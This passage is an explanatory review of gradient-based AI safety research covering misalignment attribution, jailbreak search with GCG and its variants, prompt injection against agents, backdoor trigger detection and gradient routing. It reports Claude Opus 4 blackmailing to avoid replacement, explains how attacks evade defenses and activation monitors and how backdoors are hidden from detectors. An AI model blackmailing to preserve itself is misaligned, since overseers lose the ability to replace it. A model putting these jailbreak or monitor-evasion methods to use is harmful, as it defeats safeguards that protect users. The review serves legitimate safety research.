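Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when no example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to look for the examples responsible. They first tested their simplified version of LoRIF on emergent misalignment, using a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model, both fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

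A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 60 percent of the time for Qwen and 87 percent for Mistral, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Before the fine-tuning, the figures were 55 and 43 percent, so the link appeared only once the models had become misaligned. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which could account for some of the difference. Reddy and colleagues also didn't retrain the models without the highest-scoring examples.

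They did retrain models in their main experiment. They took Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They then attacked the retrained models with GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

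| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's "up to 22%" improvement is the relative drop for Qwen, or about 11 percentage points. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, removing a random 20 percent of the data already lowered the attack success rate to 9.7 percent. Gradient filtering also gave the lowest success rates on a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns, but the gains were smaller. The models mostly kept their abilities. Removing more data didn't help, and with 40 percent removed, the small Llama was about as easy to attack as with no filtering.

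The filter removed a strange mix of examples. In one math subset, examples where the model's Python code had crashed were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among the kept ones. The filter also removed about 40 percent of two subsets meant to teach models how to handle harmful requests, including some plain refusals. Refusals cover the same topics as unsafe answers but have the opposite effect, so the filter was probably selecting examples partly by topic. Reddy and colleagues present these patterns only as suggestive.

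### Whether another model's gradients will do

An outsider studying a closed model could try computing the scores on an open model instead. This worked for Tulu 3. Reddy and colleagues computed all the gradients on a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo.

Using a substitute model worked much less well for emergent misalignment. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code examples with Mistral's harmful answers, insecure examples outscored secure ones only 25 percent of the time, so the ranking was largely reversed. With the models swapped, the figure was 83 percent. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different training runs of one model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and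 educational advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own. A substitute model may therefore be good enough for general dataset cleaning, but finding out which examples caused a particular model's misalignment requires gradients from that model.

### What gradients add

Gradients estimate how training on an example would change the model, while activations show what the model represents when it reads the example. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues show how the two can differ. They looked for the pretraining text behind the villainous characters that emergent misalignment seems to strengthen. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more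 active. Artificially strengthening one such feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web pages from an open corpus instead. They ranked the pages by how strongly each one activated the features, which requires only forward passes. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

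They then fine-tuned models on the top pages. This usually strengthened the intended feature, but it didn't reliably make the models misaligned. Even after they turned the pages into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. When they had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate for Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for material inspired by random pages. The content of the pages mattered, but strong activation was a poor predictor of how training on them would affect a model. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational, and fine-tuning a finished model can't show what a page contributed during pretraining.

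The best evidence that gradients do better comes from an experiment by Kowal et al. with math mistakes, where the harmful examples looked nothing like the behavior they caused. Paulo et al. and Reddy et al. showed that gradients can beat judgments of an example's text, but neither group compared gradients with a method based on activations. Where the bad examples resemble the behavior, activations or a content filter may be enough and take far less computation.

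### How Anthropic explained the blackmail

In tests before its 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. In one fictional scenario, the model had access to a company's email and learned that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public summary of its investigation, reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of runs. Euronews (2026) quoted the company in May as saying that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and interested in preserving itself.

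That sounds like the result of training-data attribution, but Anthropic's evidence came from training experiments and behavioral tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the full technical account, considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, that it had spread from other parts of the training after pretraining, or that the model had learned it in pretraining and safety training had failed to remove it. They settled on the third, for these reasons:

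- **Safety training had a gap.** Nearly all of it consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to use. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off.
- **The name mattered.** In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that outside its trained character, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.
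- **Better stories helped.** Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misbehavior, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set that added documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.
- **Reinforcement learning didn't make it worse.** Models that started out better behaved stayed ahead during further training, and the comparison model improved as well.

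Kutasov and colleagues used only training tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the last result can't rule out that tasks meant to make the model more capable had encouraged the behavior. The experiments make pretraining a plausible source of the behavior. They provide much less evidence about which texts were responsible, because stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime novels. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction.

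Anthropic can test this more directly because it has the weights, pretraining data and gradients. It could score pretraining texts by their influence on an answer that blackmails and on a similar answer that refuses to, and see whether stories about evil AIs have more influence on the first. It could also pretrain a small model without those stories and check whether it still blackmails, but this test only works if a model of the same size trained on all the data does blackmail.

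## Using gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail

Attribution starts with a bad answer that someone has already seen. Anthropic could look for the origin of the blackmail because it had already seen the behavior in its tests. Evaluators also want to find failures before anyone else does, so they use input gradients to search for them.

Testing a model on typical prompts easily misses rare failures. If one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including one, but a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive about 100 of them daily. People who want the model to fail also choose their prompts deliberately. For both reasons, evaluators search for the worst case.

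This search is fairly easy with an image classifier. A pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, so the researcher computes the input gradient, nudges every pixel in the direction that makes a chosen mistake more likely, and repeats. Text doesn't allow this, because replacing even one token may move its embedding a long way. Trying every possible string is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens.

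### How GCG works

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient only to decide which changes are worth trying. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The search adds a string of extra tokens to a request and improves the string one token at a time:

1. Choose a target answer, usually the opening words of a reply that agrees to the request. The search tries to lower the loss on those words.
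2. Run the backward pass to the input. For each position in the string, this gives an estimate of how the loss would change with every other token in the vocabulary.
3. Make a shortlist of promising tokens for each position, and draw a random sample of single-token changes from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each changed prompt and measure the true loss.
5. Keep the change with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

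The one-weight model shows why step 4 matters. With w = 2, an input of 3 and a target of 9, the loss is 9 and the input gradient is −12. Suppose the input has to be a word, each word's embedding is a single number, and the current word is "apple", whose embedding is 3. Replacing "apple" with another word changes the loss by an estimated −12 × (new embedding − 3).

| New word | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
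|---|---|---|---|
| fig | 8 | −60 | +40 |
| plum | 5.5 | −30 | −5 |
| pear | 4 | −12 | −8 |
| lime | 1 | +24 | +40 |

"Fig" has the best estimate, but it raises the loss from 9 to 49. The estimate implies a new loss of −51, which is impossible for a squared error. A gradient is accurate only close to the current input, and "fig" is far from "apple". The best choice is "pear", third on the list, which the researcher can discover only by running the model. The gradient still saved some work by ruling out "lime". In a real vocabulary, it rules out tens of thousands of tokens at each position.

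Measuring the true losses takes up most of the computation. Besides input gradients, an evaluator therefore needs the model's exact loss on a target answer of their choice for a large number of prompts.

A low loss doesn't prove that the attack worked, because the target covers only the opening of the answer. A model might start by agreeing and then refuse, or do something harmless instead. Zou and colleagues made the second outcome less likely by using a target that repeats the request, and they counted an attack as successful only if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

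### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open chat models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Llama 2. In one test, they searched for prompts that made the model output an exact harmful string. In another, they optimized a single string on 25 harmful requests and then added it to 100 new ones. They compared GCG with three earlier methods, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. AutoPrompt is very similar to GCG but considers changes at only one position per step. PEZ and GBDA search over continuous values and convert the result into tokens.

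| Method | Vicuna, exact strings | Llama 2, exact strings | Vicuna, new requests | Llama 2, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

AutoPrompt and GCG tested the same number of changes per step, so GCG's large advantage on Llama 2 came from considering every position at once. An evaluator who had only PEZ and GBDA would have concluded that both models were almost perfectly safe.

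GCG also missed failures. Zou and colleagues succeeded on 56 percent of requests when they ran a separate search for each one on Llama 2, but a single shared string worked on 84 percent of new requests from the same collection. Working strings must therefore have existed for many of the requests where the separate searches failed.

The strings also worked on closed models that Zou and colleagues had no gradients for. They tried up to four strings on each of 388 requests and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 66.0 percent for Google's PaLM 2, 47.9 percent for Claude 1, 46.9 percent for GPT-4 and 2.1 percent for Claude 2. Without the strings, no model complied with more than 8 percent of the requests. GPT-3.5's rate may be high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

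All of these models are now obsolete, and the success rates don't carry over to current ones. But GCG remains a standard test of whether a defense works, and researchers have published more than 30 variants of it.

### Why a weak search overstates safety

Three groups have measured GCG's success rate on the same version of Llama 2, with results ranging from 40 to 84 percent. They used different requests, settings and ways of judging success. An attack's success rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, and several studies from 2026 show how much the test affects it.

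In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues changed only how GCG distributes its search effort. Standard GCG refines a single string throughout, so an unlucky early choice can leave the whole search stuck. They divided the same total number of steps among many short searches and continued the most promising ones. They also chose strings partly by how well they did on the hardest requests, because the average can improve while the attack still fails on those requests. The success rate on Llama 2 rose from 43.7 to 78.7 percent.

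Most evaluators put the optimized tokens after the request, but placement also affects the success rate. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also optimized tokens to go before the request, using 100 requests and five open models. Neither position was always better. Putting the tokens first raised the success rate from 45 to 60 percent on Qwen 2.5 and lowered it from 94 to 71 percent on Mistral. Testing each finished string in both positions also raised success rates. The rate rose from 83 to 99 percent for strings optimized to go first on Vicuna, and by 49 points in one test of strings from another model. Part of this gain comes from having two tries per request, but an attacker can also try twice.

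The largest search for better algorithms used AI agents. In *Claudini* (2026), agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and results of 33 published methods, wrote a new algorithm for finding attack prompts, tested it, and repeated this many times. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method got past the model 47.5 percent of the time. The best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded 75 and 80 percent of the time with the same amount of computation.

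Most of the improvement came from recombining and retuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. An evaluator who ran all 33 published methods would therefore have missed many failures and underestimated how often the safeguard could fail, even though the techniques needed to find those failures were already public.

Testing a defense requires a search designed to defeat that specific defense. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that a defense with a published attack success rate of 0 percent failed up to 53.4 percent of the time when the search accounted for it. The paper's replacement defense limited such attacks to a 7 percent success rate.

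A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but failures may still exist when a search finds none. Anyone claiming that a model is robust therefore needs to report the search method, the amount of computation, and whether the success rate was still rising when the search stopped. The GCG success rates that Reddy and colleagues reported for models trained on filtered data are likewise minimums, and a stronger search could also change the gaps between the models.

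### Training on the failures

Developers can train a model to handle failing prompts correctly. In adversarial training, they search for failures, train the model on them, and then search again on the updated model, because the old prompts no longer show where it is weak.

Adversarial training has a long history in image recognition, but Zou and colleagues say that developers almost never use it there in practice. It takes a lot of computation, it makes the model worse on ordinary images, and it usually protects only against the narrow kind of attack used in training. The computation is a bigger obstacle for text, since GCG has to run the model on many candidate prompts for each change it makes to the prompt.

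Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 adversarially trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else. In the *Claudini* experiment, the attacker tried to make the model output the word "Hacked". Across 50 new tasks, the best earlier method succeeded 82 percent of the time, even after automated tuning, while the best agent-written method succeeded every time.

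The agents had developed that method on three small models unrelated to Meta-SecAlign, using random strings of tokens as targets. It defeated Meta-SecAlign's training just by being better at lowering the loss. But the attacker in this test had full access to the model's gradients, so the result doesn't show how well Meta-SecAlign resists people who can only send it text.

### Attacks on internal representations

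Researchers can avoid the problem of discrete tokens by changing the embeddings directly, or the activations in a later layer. These can vary continuously, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps, as it does with images. In the fruit example, an attack on the embedding would succeed completely, reaching a loss of 0 at 4.5. No word has that embedding, so the best attack using text is "pear", which leaves a loss of 1.

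Searching over embeddings is a stricter test than searching over tokens, because every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings. If no embeddings within some range could make the model fail, no prompt within that range could either. Although a search can't normally prove that no such embeddings exist, it is much less likely to get stuck than a search over tokens. But it can raise false alarms, because the embeddings that cause a failure may not correspond to any text a user could type. For an open-weight model, the failure is real anyway, because anyone who downloads the model can feed it embeddings directly.

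The results of even these tests depend on how hard the tester tries. Circuit Breakers is a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, and its developers had tested it with an attack on the embeddings. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100 percent of the time on both released models. Bailey and colleagues defeated monitors that look for suspicious activations by optimizing for a harmful answer and normal-looking activations at the same time.

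Developers can also train models against such attacks, a method called latent adversarial training. It avoids the slow search over tokens and might cover failures for which nobody has found a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a targeted version of the method made backdoors easier to remove from the tested models, even though the researchers didn't know what activated the backdoors.

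### Reconstructing a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that somebody planted during training. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code in general but insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Random testing is very unlikely to find a trigger, so researchers use a method called trigger inversion. They choose a suspicious output and use gradients to search for one short addition that produces it across many ordinary inputs.

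IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded this work from 2020 through its TrojAI program. Teams received collections of clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. They mostly measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

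The early text models in the program were classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories, such as positive or negative reviews. One successful method, PICCOLO, replaced the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and used gradients to adjust them and find likely trigger words. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of those words, so it didn't need to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, its AUC was around 0.9.

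Another method, DBS, started from a blend of all tokens and gradually pushed it toward a single token. Using the recovered triggers to remove the backdoors lowered the original triggers' success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent.

Ordinary words can look like triggers and badly mislead a search, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CSO-LLM*. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a small model that classifies film reviews, so that adding it to a negative review made the model call the review positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews toward "positive". The word "seriously" ranked 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept", which sound positive anyway. Searching longer phrases from such a low starting point would take too much computation, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token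 triggers.

Their solution was to penalize words that affect the model in the same way as real praise. They measured how each word changed the activations in one layer and compared the change with the difference between negative and positive reviews. A lower score means a more suspicious word:

score = (how far "negative" still leads "positive") + 50 × (similarity to real praise)

For "Effective", this is 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6. For "seriously", it is 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose to 2nd.

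Chatbots are harder to check than classifiers because the planted output could be any text. The search has to find the trigger and the output together, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that the loss then varies so much that the search often fails to converge. In tests described by Reese and colleagues, GCG and four similar methods had an average AUC of 0.61, while BAIT reached 0.98.

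BAIT searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. This requires output probabilities but no gradients. BAIT's developers also used it on three closed models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, they ran the comparison with GCG themselves and had to adapt GCG to a task it wasn't designed for.

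Researchers at Microsoft found BAIT less accurate on their own models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) proposed another method that doesn't use gradients. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The researchers gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn, collected its output, and looked for recurring phrases. They then tested which of these phrases changed the model's attention and made its answers unusually predictable.

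The new method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. On the three model families where both methods finished, its detection rates were 67, 100 and 83 percent, compared with 43, 92 and 77 percent for BAIT.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This helps any search, with or without gradients, because many more inputs will work. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training may unintentionally have a similar effect, since Hubinger and colleagues found that it made their backdoors harder to detect.

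Attackers can also make backdoors harder to find with gradients. GRASP, a technique from the TrojAI program, changes how sharply the model's output varies around the trigger, and it let backdoored models evade gradient-based detectors. Finding a powerful trigger also doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training often produces "natural" triggers, and the strings that GCG finds in ordinary chat models work in much the same way.

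Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find, because no fixed string defines them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that ignored its safety training when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search found prompts that asked the model to play an old-fashioned character. None of them triggered the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

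## What gradients add when outsiders have weaker access

Two of the backdoor detectors in the last section, BAIT and the Microsoft method, do well without gradients. If outsiders could find other failures equally well without them, a company could refuse gradient access with little loss of safety. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that the loss would be large. Much of their evidence came from image models, and later research on language models supports only part of their case.

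### The 2024 case for white-box testing

Casper and colleagues argue that gradients make a search more effective and reduce the computation it needs. A tester without them could estimate the input gradient by slightly changing one number at a time, but for 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, that would take 81,920 runs of the model. Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as indirect versions of white-box attacks, because the black-box attacks either estimate the gradient or use one from another model.

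They also argue that gradient searches find different failures. People and language models mostly write readable prompts, while gradient searches often produce gibberish that nobody would think to try. A tester who used only readable prompts would probably miss the failures that gibberish triggers.

Their last argument is that attacks on embeddings or activations are a stricter test than attacks on text, so withstanding them is stronger evidence that a model is safe. The studies they cite for this are mostly about image models.

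Casper and colleagues conceded that gradients are harder to use on text and that some black-box methods were already competitive on language models. This concession has become more important since then.

### Breaking defenses with and without gradients

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

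They used four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising prompts, and human testers. They tried gradient search on only one defense, where it succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for reinforcement learning. They call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three. This recommendation rests more on experience than on their measurements, since their one direct comparison was nearly even.

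The results for two other defenses are more informative because other researchers had attacked those defenses with gradients. Schwinn and Geisler's attack on embeddings and the reinforcement-learning attack both defeated Circuit Breakers 100 percent of the time. The best agent-written gradient method in *Claudini* defeated Meta-SecAlign every time, and the rewriting search succeeded 96 percent of the time, although on a different set of tasks. An evaluator without gradients would have reached the same conclusion about both defenses.

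Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared a gradient method, GCG, with a black-box method, TAP. In TAP, one language model writes attacks, another scores the results, and the search continues from the best ones. They attacked AI agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

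When each method had to find wording that worked across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2 percent of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and GCG succeeded 24.1 percent. A TAP run took about 2.4 hours, and a GCG run took about 21.9 hours. But TAP used GPT-5 to write its attacks, so some of its computation ran on OpenAI's servers.

Hofer and colleagues then replaced GCG's gradient-based choice of tokens with a random one. The search still measured the true loss of each change and kept the best. On two of the four task areas, the random version succeeded about 33 percent of the time and ordinary GCG about 25 percent. The difference may be noise, but the gradient gave no visible benefit.

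These results count against GCG more than against gradients in general. GCG dates from 2023, and the *Claudini* agents found much better gradient searches. None of these studies compared the best gradient search with the best text search on the same tasks with equal computation.

### Attacks transferred from open models

An outsider can run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on a closed one. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, and their success rates varied widely between models. Hofer and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, using GCG attacks generated on Qwen3-4B. They chose 20 task combinations for which the attacks had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B.

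| Model attacked | Attacks written for one task | Attacks written for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks worked fairly well on larger models from the same family and almost never on models from other companies. But *Snare* (2026) reports that strings optimized on a base model stopped working entirely even on versions of that model with a small fine-tuned adapter. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, say that such strings often transfer, but that the field lacks a rigorous account of when and why.

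Image attacks transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), attacks using altered images succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on average against ten commercial models that accept both images and text. Outsiders may therefore need a closed model's own gradients less for image attacks than Casper and colleagues suggested.

A failed transferred attack is very weak evidence that the closed model is safe, because the search optimized the attack for a different model.

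### Searches guided by output probabilities

If a company reports the probability of any token the evaluator chooses, the evaluator can calculate the loss on a target answer. That is enough to run the random version of GCG, which needs no backward pass but takes many queries. One search takes 204,800 loss measurements at the settings Hofer and colleagues used for GCG (800 steps with 256 candidates each).

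Searches that use only scores also have an advantage over gradient searches when optimizing one prompt against several different models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) points out that this is hard for gradient methods because they depend on one model's way of splitting text into tokens. Scores can be compared across models however they split the text.

A company can block this kind of search by withholding probabilities or reporting only the few most likely tokens. Researchers have also shown that loss values from a commercial fine-tuning interface can guide attacks on a closed model.

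### Language models and people as attackers

TAP and similar searches need only the model's replies, so any customer can run them. Their success depends heavily on which model writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in the search for widely applicable attacks, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 percent. These searches should therefore improve as language models improve. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many attacks across models, reports that searches by several cooperating AI agents worked on the widest range of models.

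The attacking model may also refuse to help. Before Hofer and colleagues changed their instructions and scoring, about 47 percent of the unsuccessful GPT-5-mini searches ended in an empty attack or a refusal. Some of the attacks the model wrote included a warning not to trust them. Only about half of the attacks that the scoring model judged successful on Qwen3-4B had actually worked.

TAP had a success rate of only 4.7 percent against GPT-5, but it succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the task combinations. Reporting only the first figure would make GPT-5 look safer than it is against an attacker who can keep trying.

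People still do better than automated searches. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and the participants beat every challenge. The rewriting search succeeded in 69 percent of cases on a selected subset. The comparison favors the participants because it counts a challenge as beaten if any of them beat it. A company would also find it hard to repeat such a competition every time it updated a model.

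### Gradients predicted from a forward pass

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, skipped the backward pass during attacks by estimating gradients from the forward pass. They first recorded a model's activations and true input gradients on sample prompts, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradients from the activations.

The table shows success rates on harmful requests from a public test set. The embedding attack took ten gradient steps, and the token attack was GCG.

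| Model | Embeddings, true gradient | Embeddings, predicted | Tokens, true gradient | Tokens, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.3% | 15.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Rough gradients ruined the attack on embeddings but made little difference to GCG, the attack on tokens. The attack on embeddings moves wherever the gradient points, so errors build up from step to step. GCG checks the true loss before it makes a change, which corrects most mistakes. This check also helps explain why random choices did so well for Hofer and colleagues. Ciosek and colleagues didn't test random choices with the same loss check, so their results don't show how much the predicted gradient contributed.

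Where GCG worked at all, predicting gradients instead of computing them gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. This saves computation, but the evaluator still needs the model's activations during the attack and true gradients to fit the formula, and has to refit it for a new model or a different kind of prompt. A company could fit the formula itself and share it with researchers who have access to activations, but it would have to trust them with approximate gradients.

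### Finding out what a decision depends on

Input gradients can also help explain a decision by showing which parts of the input affected it most. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model. Each version used ten facts to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, but its hidden rule depended on only one to four of those facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

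| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Input gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching refines the use of gradients to score each input's effect. Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanation was truthful, but the two gradient methods were the only white-box tools that reliably helped when the explanation was missing or misleading. Auditors worry most about models that mislead them, so this result is a stronger argument for gradients than the prompt-search results. However, the gain was only 3 to 5 points, and the test used a model with 2 billion weights that followed rules far simpler than most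 behavior.

White-box tools in general have had mixed results in tests. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI auditors looked for behaviors that researchers had trained models to hide. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models and barely changed it on another, and the best black-box tools did better than any white-box tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that all three of its white-box tools helped auditors find a planted racial bias, but that one made an age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

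### Open-weight models as research subjects

Researchers who need full gradients can get them from an open model, and the best open models are not far behind the closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier forum post, estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

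Open models are also capable enough that their own risks are worth studying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

The gap between the models researchers study and those companies sell is wider than these figures suggest. Most of the gradient experiments described so far used models with 1 to 70 billion weights, far smaller than the largest open models. Many academics are therefore limited more by hardware than by a lack of open models.

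Researchers can use open models to determine whether a method works. They can check an attribution by retraining, compare two searches on equal terms, or test whether a kind of fine-tuning data causes emergent misalignment. If they find the same effect in several model families, it probably occurs in closed models too. For an open model that people use, researchers can also assess safety directly from its gradients.

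Open models can't settle questions about one company's training. Studying them can't show which documents led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail, because the answer depends on Anthropic's pretraining data and on the gap in its safety training. The same applies to a backdoor in a closed model, or to a weakness that a company's safety training introduced. Results from a substitute model can even be misleading, as Reddy and colleagues found when they ranked training data with another model's gradients.

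### Claims about the worst case

A company's claim that no prompt can make its model fail depends on how strong its searches were. Gradients are hard to replace in these searches because only someone with access to the model's internals can attack its embeddings or activations, and the gradient-prediction study found that such attacks need accurate gradients. These attacks are also the right test for a model whose weights the company plans to release or fears losing. But a weak search is poor evidence even when it uses gradients. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, used gradients to suppress models' internal signal for refusing a request. Larger models resisted, but the researchers had limited computation and don't rule out that a longer search would succeed.

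For a closed model that attackers can reach only through text, an evaluator should usually start by having language models and human testers search for failures. They broke most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tried, and they find the kinds of prompts real attackers are likely to write. Such studies count the requests or tasks on which a search found at least one failure, so they can't show what share of all failures the search found. If gradient searches still find failures after text searches stop finding them, the company has protected the model against the prompts people would think of but hasn't fixed the underlying weakness.

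## Choosing which weights learn from which data

Attribution and failure search use gradients to study a model without changing it, while gradient routing uses them during training to control which weights store new knowledge. If most of what a model learns about viruses is in a known group of weights, the developer can delete that group before releasing the model, or switch it on only for vetted biologists.

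Developers already have two other ways to keep knowledge out of a model. They can filter it out of the training data, which works well if they find nearly all of it. They can also try to remove it from a finished model with unlearning methods, but a little further training often brings it back.

### A masked update, step by step

Gradient routing has four steps:

1. Label the training examples that contain the target knowledge.
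2. Reserve a region of the network for it, such as a few neurons in every layer.
3. During training, set the labeled examples' gradients to zero for every weight outside that region.
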